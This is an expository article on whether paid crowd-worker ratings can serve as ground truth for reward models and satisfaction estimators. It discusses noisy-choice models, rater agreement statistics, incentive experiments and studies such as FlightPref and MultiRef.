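# Crowd-worker ratings as ground truth for learned measures of AI assistant quality

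## What crowd ratings are used to prove

A learned quality measure is a model trained to predict how good an AI assistant's behaviour is. Developers use these measures because assistants produce far more answers than people can read. The measures also need testing, and a common test compares their output with ratings by crowd-workers, people paid to do small tasks online, usually through a platform or a contractor firm.

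Suppose a company collects 1,000 pairs of answers, each pair from two assistants responding to the same question. A crowd-worker reads each pair and picks the better answer or marks a tie. The learned measure scores both answers, and the one with the higher score counts as its prediction. Workers mark 100 ties, which the company drops. On the other 900 pairs, the prediction matches the worker's choice 657 times, so the company reports an accuracy of 73%.

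Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) define accuracy this way in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, also excluding ties, although their voters are visitors to a public comparison site who judge answers to their own questions. The company's accuracy figure measures agreement with 900 choices by hired readers, which may not all be right. The test uses those choices as its ground truth, the values treated as correct, so when a worker chose the worse answer, a measure that picked the better one is marked wrong. Excluding ties also makes the test easier than actual use, where the measure will still have to score pairs that a reader could not separate.

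### Reward models and satisfaction estimators

A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs one number. Engineers usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model to turn its internal state into a single score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The training data are pairs of answers in which a person or an automatic check has labelled one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training lowers a penalty, which for each pair is log(1 + exp(R(rejected) − R(chosen))), where R is the score. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 1.31 when the chosen answer scores one point lower. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

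Developers then use the scores to train the assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and picking the best of several draft answers. If a reward model gives high scores to the wrong qualities, the assistant's answers can therefore show those qualities too.

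A satisfaction estimator predicts how content a user was with a conversation or with a single reply in it. The idea predates current chatbots; PARADISE, a framework for judging spoken dialogue systems, dates from 1997. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the estimator receives the conversation so far, the latest request, the reply and a summary of how the same user rated earlier replies. It outputs a score from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as satisfied. Other estimators look for cues in the dialogue. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) lists cues such as thanking the assistant and repeating the same question. Neither cue is conclusive. People also say thanks out of politeness, for example.

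A stranger can read two answers and judge which is better, but satisfaction depends on the user. A short recommendation that pleases someone who likes direct answers will disappoint someone who wanted detailed steps. Wang and colleagues took their labels from the people who had held the conversations. Of the nine earlier methods and benchmarks in their comparison, only PARADISE used direct feedback from the original users.

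### Ratings in place of an answer key

Some answers can be checked without a rater. A mathematics problem has a correct result, a programmer can run tests on code, and a short script can confirm that a reply avoids the letter "u". Malik and colleagues chose tasks with right and wrong answers for most of their benchmark because preferences are subjective. They also included questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to test whether a reward model scores some of these answers higher than others.

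Most requests to an assistant, such as for a travel plan or a letter of condolence, have no answer key or test to check the response against, so developers rely on human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable people may disagree.

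A worker's choice between answers can represent a user's only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail on its own: the worker has read the answers, prefers one, reports that preference honestly, and wants similar things to the user.

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for a response from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a conference paper on whether preference data contain preferences, that rating tasks collect such responses too. If the form requires a choice, a rater with no preference must still make one. The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from preferences that a rater forms on the spot, based on whatever stands out. Those preferences are real at the time but may be gone a week later.

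A worker paid a fixed fee per task earns less per hour by reading closely. Workers can also give dishonest ratings without intending to cheat, as when they pick the answer the employer seems to want. Even an honest preference may not match what the user needs. For example, a worker with no medical training may prefer the more reassuring of two replies about a drug when the patient needed the one with the correct dose.

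If each of the four conditions held for 90% of ratings, and failures were independent, all four would hold for about 66% of ratings. These figures are invented, but in real data, too, a careful choice and a guess are recorded the same way, as a click on "A".

The assumptions are sometimes reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues name three favourable conditions: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they have stable views about it, and the rating form does not distort those views. Pairs in which one answer is plainly better probably meet these conditions, but a quality measure least needs testing on those pairs.

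### The noisy-choice model

To get from choices back to quality, researchers need a user model, meaning a set of assumptions that link what a person wants to what that person does or answers. The standard one is the noisy-choice model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. For two answers it is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

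Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A, and R(A) and R(B) are how good that person considers each answer. The coefficient b sets how closely the person's choices follow R. At b = 0 the person picks either answer with equal probability, and as b grows without limit, the probability of picking the answer they consider better approaches 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often omits b, which amounts to setting it to 1. The training penalty for reward models given above is derived from this formula with b = 1.

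A near-even split of votes can mean that two answers are about equally good or that the workers paid little attention, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone. Suppose answer A is worth 2, answer B is worth 1, and a worker picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−b × gap)), where the gap is the difference in worth and b is higher for more careful workers. A worker with b = 1 picks A 73% of the time, a careful one with b = 3 picks it 95% of the time, and a hurried one with b = 0.25 picks it only 56% of the time. The worker with b = 1 would also pick A 56% of the time if the gap were 0.25 instead of 1, because the probability depends only on the product of b and the gap.

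One way to estimate b is to have the same people answer some questions for which the researcher has fixed what counts as good. Ghosal and colleagues propose this and advise guessing low when it is impossible, because an overestimate of b treats every slip as firm evidence of what the person wants, while guessing too low mainly makes the estimate of what they want less certain than it could have been.

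*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the model to earlier work in psychology and economics, where each option has a hidden value that a person perceives with some noise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify it differently in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If all that is known about a person is that they settle for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, the Boltzmann distribution adds the fewest assumptions, and a wider margin means a lower b.

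Much of the appeal of crowd ratings is that adding voters helps whenever b in the formula is above zero, because the better answer then gets more than half of the expected votes. If each worker picks the better answer with probability 73%, independently of the others, the majority of five workers is right about 88% of the time and the majority of 25 more than 99% of the time. By this reasoning, an employer can make up for mediocre raters by hiring more of them.

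That conclusion holds only if raters make the kind of errors the formula describes. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, objects that the usual models treat people as having fixed preferences, a constant amount of noise and no bias, whereas real feedback varies with the person, the setting and the rater's energy and motivation. A lower b can represent tiredness, but no positive b can represent a bias that makes people favour the worse answer. With such a bias, adding votes makes the majority less accurate. If each worker picks the better answer with probability 40%, the majority of five is right 32% of the time and the majority of 25 only 15%.

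### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is how closely ratings agree when the same person or other people repeat them. A worker who rates a reply 4 out of 5 on Monday and the same reply 2 on Thursday is an unreliable rater of that reply. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) sets out the classical theory, in which every observed score is a true score plus an error, and reliability is the squared correlation between observed and true scores. Since nobody can observe the true scores, researchers estimate reliability from repeated ratings.

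Validity is how far a rating reflects the thing it is meant to measure. Suppose an employer wants to know whether replies help people act on a problem, but a worker takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The worker's ratings may be highly reliable, with the same replies rated the same way every week, and still not measure what the employer wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues also use "helpful" as their example, noting that it can be read as "emotionally supportive" too, and point out that no check on a rater's consistency will expose the problem.

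Random error is independent between raters, so averaging their ratings reduces it. If a reply deserves a 4 and five workers give it 5, 3, 4, 5 and 3, the average is 4. If a single rating is typically off by one point, the average of four is off by about half a point and the average of 100 by about a tenth.

Shared error occurs when many raters are wrong in the same direction. For example, a reply might deserve a 2 because it confidently states a false date. If five workers who do not know the date rate it 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, the average is 4, and averaging the ratings of 500 such workers would not bring it closer to 2. Shared error can even raise reliability, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

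### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually report how well raters agree, and the simplest figure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label alike. Its weakness is that two people who label at random will also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two raters would match if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

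Suppose two workers each label 100 replies as acceptable or poor. In one batch nearly all the replies are acceptable; in the other about half are.

| | Mostly acceptable batch | Evenly mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 78 | 40 |
| Both say poor | 2 | 40 |
| They disagree (half each way) | 20 | 20 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 79% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.05 | 0.60 |

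In the mostly acceptable batch, each worker labels 88 of the 100 replies "acceptable" and 12 "poor". Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 78.9% of replies (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). The observed agreement of 80% is only slightly higher, so kappa is 0.011/0.211, or 0.05. The workers agreed on only two of the replies that each called poor, so the 80% agreement is very little evidence that they can identify poor replies.

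The low kappa does not prove that the workers were careless. As Vanbelle and colleagues explain, kappa depends on how much the rated items differ, and a batch with few poor replies gives raters little to tell apart. Some researchers therefore omit kappa when the data are lopsided. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) cites Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990) on high agreement with low kappa and instead uses measures such as PABAK, which sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the labels. Reporting the counts is safer, because PABAK is 0.60 for both batches in the table and so hides the problem with the poor replies.

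The same arithmetic applies when one of the two "raters" is a learned measure. If workers label 80% of replies as satisfying, an estimator that always outputs "satisfied" has 80% accuracy and a kappa of zero.

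## Paid workers playing the users of an assistant

To test whether a learned measure has recovered what a person wants, a researcher can hire crowd-workers, give each of them a set of preferences, and ask them to use an assistant as if those preferences were their own. The researcher can then check the measure against the assigned preferences, an answer key that most requests to an assistant lack. The method works only if the workers pursue the assigned goal about as hard as a user pursues a real one, which depends partly on how the researcher pays them.

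### A flight-booking game with assigned preferences

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a game called FlightPref. They randomly paired workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One worker plays a customer and the other a new personal assistant who books the customer's flights. The customer receives eight numbers, each −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which set how much the customer should like or dislike features such as a given airline or a high price. A flight's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its number.

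In the first round, both players see three flights, and the customer writes a message describing the best one. In each of the next five rounds, they see three new flights, and the assistant either chooses one immediately or asks for another message. After a wrong choice, the customer has to write again. A session has six of these games, each with new preferences.

Workers earned $4 for a session of about 30 minutes, plus $0.20 for every 25 points. A correct choice by the assistant earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for help lost 20. Turning a wrong choice into a right one was worth 125 points, or $1.00, as much as the base pay for seven and a half minutes, so customers had good reason to spend time on a clear message. The researchers admitted only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate who had taken an active part in a 15-minute trial of the game.

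The inference method starts with every set of preferences equally likely and revises the probabilities after each message. To do so it needs a user model, which Lin and colleagues built from two reasons a customer might have for writing a message: to get the right flight now, or to describe their tastes so that the assistant can choose alone later. In simplified form,

P(message | preferences) = a × P(message | aim is this flight) + (1 − a) × P(message | aim is to describe tastes)

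The researchers set a to 0.5. For the first aim, they used the noisy-choice model to link preferences to the flight the customer has in mind. They set b to infinity in this case because customers nearly always described the best flight.

Suppose a customer writes "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive, and the method compares two explanations, that the customer likes JetBlue or that the customer likes expensive flights. Both lead to the same flight, so the first term is the same for both, say 0.3. Someone describing their tastes is much more likely to write "JetBlue" if they like the airline, say with probability 0.6 rather than 0.1. With equal weights, the totals are 0.45 and 0.20, so the probability that the customer likes JetBlue rises from 50% to 69%. A method that considered only the flight would leave it at 50%.

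To test the estimates, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of three flights and counted how often the estimated and assigned preferences led to the same choice. Guessing would score 33%. The full method scored 59.1%, a version that used only the implied choice of flight scored 52.8%, and a version that treated messages only as descriptions of taste scored 57.8%. Knowing three of the eight preference numbers exactly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%. Most of the improvement over the flight-only version came from what customers wrote about their tastes. The choices became more informative as a game went on, because customers kept mentioning the same strong preferences, while each new choice depended on all eight features.

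Lin and colleagues assigned the customers' preferences, so they could compare the estimates with the truth directly. Nobody rated anything, so there is no rater agreement to report. The result is limited in scope. The test set consisted of the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813, in which the two players had understood each other best, so it probably includes few customers who hurried or misread their preferences. The assigned preferences were also unlike real ones, since a customer was as likely to want a high price as a low one. Lin and colleagues suggest that later work should study how people communicate their actual preferences.

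Researchers still use flight choice with hidden preferences as a test. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) takes a recommendation task from Qiu and colleagues (2026) that describes each flight by its departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It again uses a calculation instead of ratings as the standard, comparing language models with an ideal assistant that keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences and updates those probabilities after each choice.

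### A picture game in which the model learns from replies

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) gave workers a goal but no preferences. In their game, MultiRef, a worker and a model see the same ten abstract silhouettes in different orders. The worker also sees which three to five are targets and describes them for the model to select. Only the worker can write, and only the model can select or deselect. They succeed when the model has selected exactly the targets, and fail if it hasn't done so after 20 turns.

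The researchers wanted to find out whether a model can improve by rereading its past conversations. If it selects the wrong picture, the worker will probably write something like "no, try again", and if it selects the right one, the worker will say "good" or move on to the next target. These signals are much easier to recognise than the pictures themselves. The method, called RESPECT, runs in rounds:

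1. Workers play about 330 games with the current model.
2. A copy of the original, untrained model looks at each selection together with the messages around it and labels the worker's feedback. In the simplest version the label is positive or negative.
3. The researchers retrain the playing model on the selections that received a positive label, using the games from all rounds so far.

They also tried a neutral label and training methods that used negative feedback, but the simplest version worked best. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Pairs of human players succeeded every time. The improvement could have come from workers learning how to talk to the model, so in the last round the researchers tested the initial model again alongside the trained one. The initial model succeeded in 33% of games, about the same as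 at the start.

Those success rates do not depend on anyone's opinion, because the game records whether the model found the targets. Chen and colleagues used ratings to check whether the automatic labels matched what the speakers meant. They paid workers to go through about 1,000 turns of conversation from each round. For each turn, the rater first chose the selection that the instruction called for. The rater then saw what the model had done and what the speaker wrote next, and judged whether the speaker was satisfied.

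Three raters each reviewed 5% of these conversations. All three agreed on whether the model's selection was correct in 85% of cases, and all three made exactly the same selection in 65%. Agreement on whether the speaker was satisfied was 93%. This figure is probably not high just because nearly all the labels were the same, a problem described in the previous section, because the automatic method found two to three negative turns for every positive one in the early rounds. If a quarter of turns are positive, three raters who label at random in that proportion will all agree only 44% of the time.

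The raters broadly supported the automatic labels, judging more than 90% of the turns that the method labelled positive to be positive or neutral. Overall agreement was lower, at somewhat more than 60% of turns, largely because the model's instructions favoured "negative" for unclear turns. The method therefore missed many satisfied speakers but seldom counted a dissatisfied one as satisfied. Missing satisfied speakers is the safer error because the method trains on positive turns.

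All of this measures whether readers of a conversation draw the same conclusion, since nobody asked the speakers themselves. The raters came from the same group of 33 trained workers who had played the game, so they knew how it was usually played and may have agreed more than outsiders would. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) describes a more direct approach, in which workers chatted with a dialogue agent and rated each of its responses from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3 to 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to separate the two classes more cleanly. These raters didn't have to guess someone else's satisfaction, but they were still chatting because it was their job.

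Pay shaped the behaviour in MultiRef too. Workers earned $0.81 per game, plus a bonus for success, and games took less than two minutes on average. Their hourly earnings rose from about $13 to about $23 as the model improved and games got shorter. Workers who left early or missed a turn received nothing, so they had to keep talking to the model, whereas a frustrated user can close the window, which is a sign of dissatisfaction. The surveys paid $0.06 per turn, or $0.08 if the annotation involved an error. The difference presumably covered extra work, but it also gave raters a small reason to report errors.

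The survey form allowed for one kind of mistake that speakers tend to accept. A speaker describes one target and the model accidentally selects another that also helps to finish the game, so the speaker may say nothing or even approve. Raters could mark such a speaker as satisfied even though the selection was incorrect. In these cases, the speaker's reply reflects real satisfaction but is a poor sign of whether the model understood the instruction.

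Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model became specialised in this one game and that feedback may be harder to interpret in tasks such as summarisation. They point to concurrent work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024), who extracted similar feedback from large and varied collections of conversations.

### A simulated worker

Both games paid bonuses for doing well, while many rating tasks pay the same for a careful answer as for a guess. In *Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality*, Hedderich and Oulasvirta (2024) simulate what a worker will do under different arrangements. Computational rationality is the theory that people choose the actions that serve them best, given what they know and can do. The simulated worker can select a task, answer its next question carefully or carelessly, or quit. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward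 over a whole session.

Careful and careless answers bring the same pay, but a careful answer also brings some enjoyment, which can be negative if the task is dull. The reward contains no penalty for time, but the worker's time is limited and careful answers use more of it. A minute spent on one question can't be spent earning money elsewhere.

This effect can be strong. In a hypothetical case, a worker has an hour, every question pays $0.20, a careful answer takes two minutes and a careless one takes half a minute. If questions do not run out and nobody checks the answers, careful work earns $6 and careless work earns $24. To prefer careful work, the worker would have to value the enjoyment of each careful answer at more than $0.60, three times the pay.

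The authors checked whether the simulation reproduced eight findings about real workers from earlier research. Four concern which tasks workers take on. The simulated worker did more questions when the pay was higher or the task was more interesting, did fewer when each question took longer, and responded more to pay than to interest. Two concern carelessness. The simulated worker answered nearly every question carelessly when there were no checks, but answered most of them carefully when there were. The checks were hidden gold questions, whose answers the employer already knows, and a reputation score that a worker must keep up to get tasks. The other two findings are that workers try several tasks before settling on one, and that they give up searching when the list of tasks is long.

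Hedderich and Oulasvirta compare only the direction of trends, and they did not fit the simulation to data from a particular platform. Some of the matches are also weak evidence, such as the preference for better-paid tasks, which follows from building the simulated workers to maximise pay. The change in behaviour when checks appear is more informative, because the researchers did not program it and simpler simulations, in which a worker is always careful or always careless, can't reproduce it.

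The simulation probably exaggerates how careless people are. Among the studies that the authors review, researchers in one suspected about a quarter of translators of cheating, and those in another removed 51% of their workers for suspected cheating. Both figures are high, but the simulation implies that nearly everyone would be careless. Real workers often have a reputation to protect, which explains part of the difference. Many also have a wish to be honest or helpful that the simulated worker lacks.

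If the simulation is right about the direction, a worker's carefulness depends on working conditions. The same simulated worker becomes more careless when many other tasks are available and no reputation score follows it between employers, because losing one employer then does the worker little harm. Making a task more interesting stops attracting extra work once checks disappear, because the worker earns more by rushing than by enjoying the questions. The b that a researcher estimates in the noisy-choice model under one set of checks may therefore not hold under another.

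### A mistake that costs the user $2 and the worker $0.05

In the two games, researchers knew the goal and could compare behaviour with it. Usually the goal is unknown, and an observer has to infer from behaviour how much a mistake matters. An observer who watches paid workers and assumes they have the same incentives as users can get this badly wrong.

Suppose an assistant makes a mistake that takes a minute to correct, and that both a user and a worker value a minute at $0.20. Leaving the mistake in place costs the user $2 but costs the worker only $0.05 of bonus. Correcting it would leave the user $1.80 better off and the worker $0.15 worse off, so the worker doesn't correct it. An observer who assumes that the worker has a user's incentives and always makes the better choice would conclude that the mistake costs the user less than $0.20.

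The observer might switch to the noisy-choice model and hope that a suitable value of b will correct the error. The model gives

P(correct the mistake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(L − 0.20)))

where L is what the person loses if the mistake stays, in dollars. With b = 10, the user corrects the mistake more than 99.9% of the time and the worker 18% of the time.

Now suppose the observer sees workers correct 18% of such mistakes and solves the equation for L, which gives L = 0.20 − 1.50/b. With the right value, b = 10, the inferred loss is $0.05, which is what the worker stands to lose but only a fortieth of the user's $2 loss. With b = 100 the inferred loss is $0.185, and with b = 1 it is −$1.30, which would mean that the person likes the mistake. No positive value of b gives a loss above $0.20, so none can give the user's loss.

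Knowing the true loss would not help the observer find a suitable b either. With L = 2, correcting the mistake is the better option, and no positive b makes the formula predict that people will favour the worse one, so it cannot produce a figure as low as 18%. The workers are choosing fairly consistently, for a reason the observer has left out.

The reason is that pay has changed one side of the comparison and not the other. The user weighs $2 against $0.20. For the worker, the bonus shrinks the first amount to a fortieth, but a minute is still worth $0.20. Changing b multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so it can make the choice more or less consistent but can't change which amount is larger. If the bonus is always a fortieth of the user's loss, the worker's gain from correcting a mistake is

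loss/40 − 0.20 = (loss − 8)/40

The worker therefore behaves like a user whose b is 40 times smaller and who values a minute at $8. A smaller b can't account for the value of time, which needs a separate number.

The table shows the consequences for mistakes of different sizes, with b = 10 for both people.

| User's loss | Worker's lost bonus | User corrects it | Worker corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
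| $0.10 | $0.0025 | 27% | 12% |
| $2 | $0.05 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| $8 | $0.20 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| $20 | $0.50 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Users correct most mistakes that cost them more than $0.20, but workers correct most mistakes only above $8. A satisfaction estimator that treats silence as approval would do well on the users' conversations, but on the workers' conversations it would count most mistakes that cost a user between $0.20 and $8 as acceptable.

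An employer who sets the bonus knows the factor of 40 and can multiply the worker's inferred loss by it. The employer must also know how much a minute is worth to the worker, which varies between people and with the other work on offer. The employer can estimate this by varying the bonus at random and seeing when workers start correcting mistakes. If the bonus does not depend on the mistake, a worker who cares only about pay will behave the same whether the mistake costs a user $2 or $2,000, so no method can infer the size of the loss from the worker's behaviour.

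FlightPref and MultiRef avoid much of this problem. In FlightPref, base pay came to about $0.13 a minute, so with $1.00 at stake, it was worth spending several minutes writing to prevent a wrong choice. In MultiRef, a wrong selection keeps the game from ending, so correcting it usually saves the worker time. Rating tasks normally offer neither incentive, because the rated answer has no further effect on the worker.

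### Inferring goals from the behaviour of assistant users

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers someone's goals from their behaviour. It is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal and works out how to behave. IRL appeals to developers of assistants because users leave long records of what they did but seldom leave ratings. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (2017) proposed using it on the logs of search engines and similar systems. A preliminary test used records of visitors' movements in a museum to see whether different types of visitor had different goals.

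Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a full procedure in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*. They describe a user's session as a series of states, such as a page of search results, and actions, such as clicking or rewording a query. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method estimates how rewarding each state is from many unrated sessions. An algorithm then changes how the system responds so that users reach rewarding states more easily. Users adapt to the new system, and the procedure repeats with records of their new sessions.

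Their main method for the first step assumes that a series of actions becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. This is the noisy-choice model with b = 1, applied to whole sessions instead of pairs of answers. The procedure also assumes that users broadly share the same goal, try to get as much as possible out of the system, and keep using it if it gives them something of value.

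Those assumptions are plausible for people searching for themselves, but paid workers can violate all of them. The MultiRef players continued because they would have lost their pay if they stopped. Workers and users have different goals, so an estimate from a record that mixes them would fit neither group. IRL would recover the incentives in the workers' contract if it were applied to the $2 example.

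Li and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated users. In the first experiment, each simulated system had 64 states. A quarter of them gave the user a reward of 1, and the rest gave nothing. The researchers compared rewards inferred from behaviour alone with rewards recovered from sessions that came with a score. They measured success by the user's expected reward from the final system, averaged over 40 systems. The difficulty depended on how many states could follow each action.

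| Possible next states | Initial system | Improved using scores | Improved using behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 3.86 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.21 | 4.04 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.21 | 2.45 |

When users behaved optimally, behaviour alone brought 92% of the improvement that the scores did with 8 possible next states, but only 35% with 32. When 60% of the sessions came from simulated users who did the opposite of what served them, the final value fell to 3.41 with 8 next states and to 1.92 with 32. Conversations with an assistant can go in far more than 32 directions, so the results for 32 states are probably the most relevant to them.

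The researchers calculated the "scores" in this comparison from the true rewards instead of collecting them from workers, so the scores contain no error. The experiment therefore shows how much a perfect rater would add to behavioural data, but reveals little about a hurried one. It also can't show whether inferred rewards match real satisfaction, because simulated users have no satisfaction beyond the rewards that the researchers assigned.

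Testing that would mean using IRL to infer rewards from the records of real users and comparing them with the same users' ratings. Researchers have already made this comparison for more conventional estimators. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) describes a regression model that predicts how users will rate a whole conversation with an assistant. Across 14 subject areas, its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with users' ratings, which means they account for about 36% of the variation in ratings.

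A match with users' ratings would not settle how to handle behaviour that does not follow from the person's goals. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) examines this problem in general. It starts from the reward-rational choice framework, which Milli developed with Jeon and Dragan and which treats any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options that the observer has to work out. When a person says nothing after a mistake, for example, the observer has to recognise that the person could have objected. Milli then studies people who depart from the framework's assumptions, such as a person who gives in to temptation and chooses something they would have preferred not to have available. She shows that an observer who models this person as rational cannot recover the preferences they held before the temptation arose. The $2 example has the same structure,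 with pay in place of temptation.

Many kinds of behaviour on recommender systems are hard to interpret, so Milli proposes relying on one explicit signal that is rare but clear, such as a user choosing "don't show me this". The system learns from those cases how clicks, replies and other behaviour relate to what users value. She applied the approach to millions of Twitter users. An assistant could learn in the same way from its actual users pressing a complaint button. Paid workers would be a poor substitute, because pressing the button takes time and their pay may not depend on whether they do.

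## Experiments that changed what workers were paid

If a worker's care depends on incentives, as the simulated worker and the $2 example suggest, an employer should be able to get better ratings by paying more or by tying pay to quality. Researchers have tested both by randomly offering workers different pay for the same task. Their results look contradictory, partly because pay can change who accepts the work, how much each person does, and how well they do it.

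All three affect average accuracy. Suppose careful workers judge 80% of replies correctly and hurried workers 60%. At low pay, equal numbers of each accept the job, and the average is 70%. If better pay attracts three careful workers for every hurried one, the average rises to 75%, even though nobody works differently. If equal numbers accept but each hurried worker rates three times as many replies as a careful one, accuracy across all ratings falls to 65%.

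Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, kept differences in who accepted each task from affecting their results. In most of their experiments on Mechanical Turk, workers accepted a task advertised at $0.50 and only then learned which bonus, if any, they could earn. This method can't compare advertised rates, because most workers would choose the better-paid listing. To compare those rates, the researchers first paid workers $0.05 to agree to receive notices of future tasks, then randomly assigned which version each worker could see. Similar numbers of workers completed each version.

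Such designs isolate the effect of pay on how well people work, but they can't show what kind of worker a higher advertised rate attracts. An employer who raises pay on the open market gets both effects at once.

### Higher pay for the same task

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers a fixed amount per task and let them do as many as they liked. Workers who were paid more did more tasks but did them no better. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, in which people judge an amount against a figure they have already seen. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not make them try harder. A quota system, which paid workers only when they reached a set target, produced better work for less money than paying for each piece.

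When each worker supplies a larger share of the ratings, averaging removes less of their individual error. If 1,000 ratings come from 20 workers instead of 50, each worker's habits have more influence on the average.

Ho and colleagues found that higher pay could improve quality too. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. The base payment was $0.50. One group had no bonus, another received an extra $1 regardless of performance, and a third received an extra $1 for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They also told half of each group that they would be paid if they found at least one mistake. The other half worked under the usual terms, in which an employer can reject poor work, leaving the worker with no pay and a lower approval rating.

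The table shows how many more or fewer mistakes workers found, on average, than workers with neither a bonus nor a guarantee. The zero in the right-hand column follows from the other differences.

| | Usual terms | Payment guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 (baseline) | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | 0 |
| $1 for finding enough mistakes | +1.3 | no significant change from +1.3 |

Under the usual terms, the unconditional $1 bonus improved the work as much as the performance bonus did, but it cost more. Fewer than half the workers earned the performance bonus, so the average payment was $0.97, compared with $1.50 under the unconditional bonus. Each additional mistake found cost about $0.36 with the performance bonus and $0.77 with the unconditional one.

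The evidence for either gain in this experiment is modest. If the bonuses had no effect, differences this large would still arise about 4% of the time, and the researchers tested only for improvement. The evidence that guaranteeing payment did harm is slightly stronger. That harm suggests that workers on ordinary terms put in some effort because they fear having their work rejected, even when the employer hasn't stated a standard.

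### What workers believe will be paid for

Ho and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

U(q) = p × P(base given q) + b × P(bonus given q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the time and effort the worker needs to produce work of quality q. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about being paid, which may be wrong. Standard economic models of employment leave out this uncertainty about the base payment.

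Suppose a worker thinks that hurried work has an 80% chance of being accepted and a 20% chance of earning a bonus, while careful work is certain to be accepted and has a 70% chance of earning a bonus. Careful work takes extra time and effort, which the worker values at $0.25.

| Offer | Expected extra pay for careful work | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.10 | hurried |
| $1.50 | $0.30 | careful |
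| $1.50, guaranteed | $0 | hurried |
| $0.50 plus a possible $0.05 | $0.125 | hurried |
| $0.50 plus a possible $1 | $0.60 | careful |

This model can also explain earlier experiments in which higher pay did not improve quality. Ho and colleagues point out that those tasks were often so easy that workers did them well even for low pay, or came with instructions that may have made clear what work was good enough. In either case, higher pay would not make workers more worried about rejection.

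However, one of the proofreading results does not fit the model, which predicts that a larger unconditional payment will make no difference once payment is guaranteed. The reported differences imply that the extra dollar led workers with a guarantee to find about 1.5 more mistakes, a gain at least as large as for workers without one. Perhaps some workers did not trust the guarantee, or felt they should do good work in return for good pay.

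Ho and colleagues tested one version of the gratitude explanation with a different task, in which workers judged whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers offered $0.50 who then learned they would get an extra $1 did no better than workers offered $1.50 from the start. Both groups did better than workers paid only $0.50. The result counts against gratitude for a pleasant surprise as the explanation, but not against a more general feeling of obligation towards an employer who pays well.

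Workers who could earn the extra dollar by getting 80% of the pairs right did better than every other group. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence than the first proofreading experiment provided.

### The size of the bonus and the target

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, had already compared a wide range of social and financial incentives on a task much closer to rating. Workers answered questions about content that the researchers gave them. Most of the incentives had only weak effects on accuracy. The exceptions combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer.

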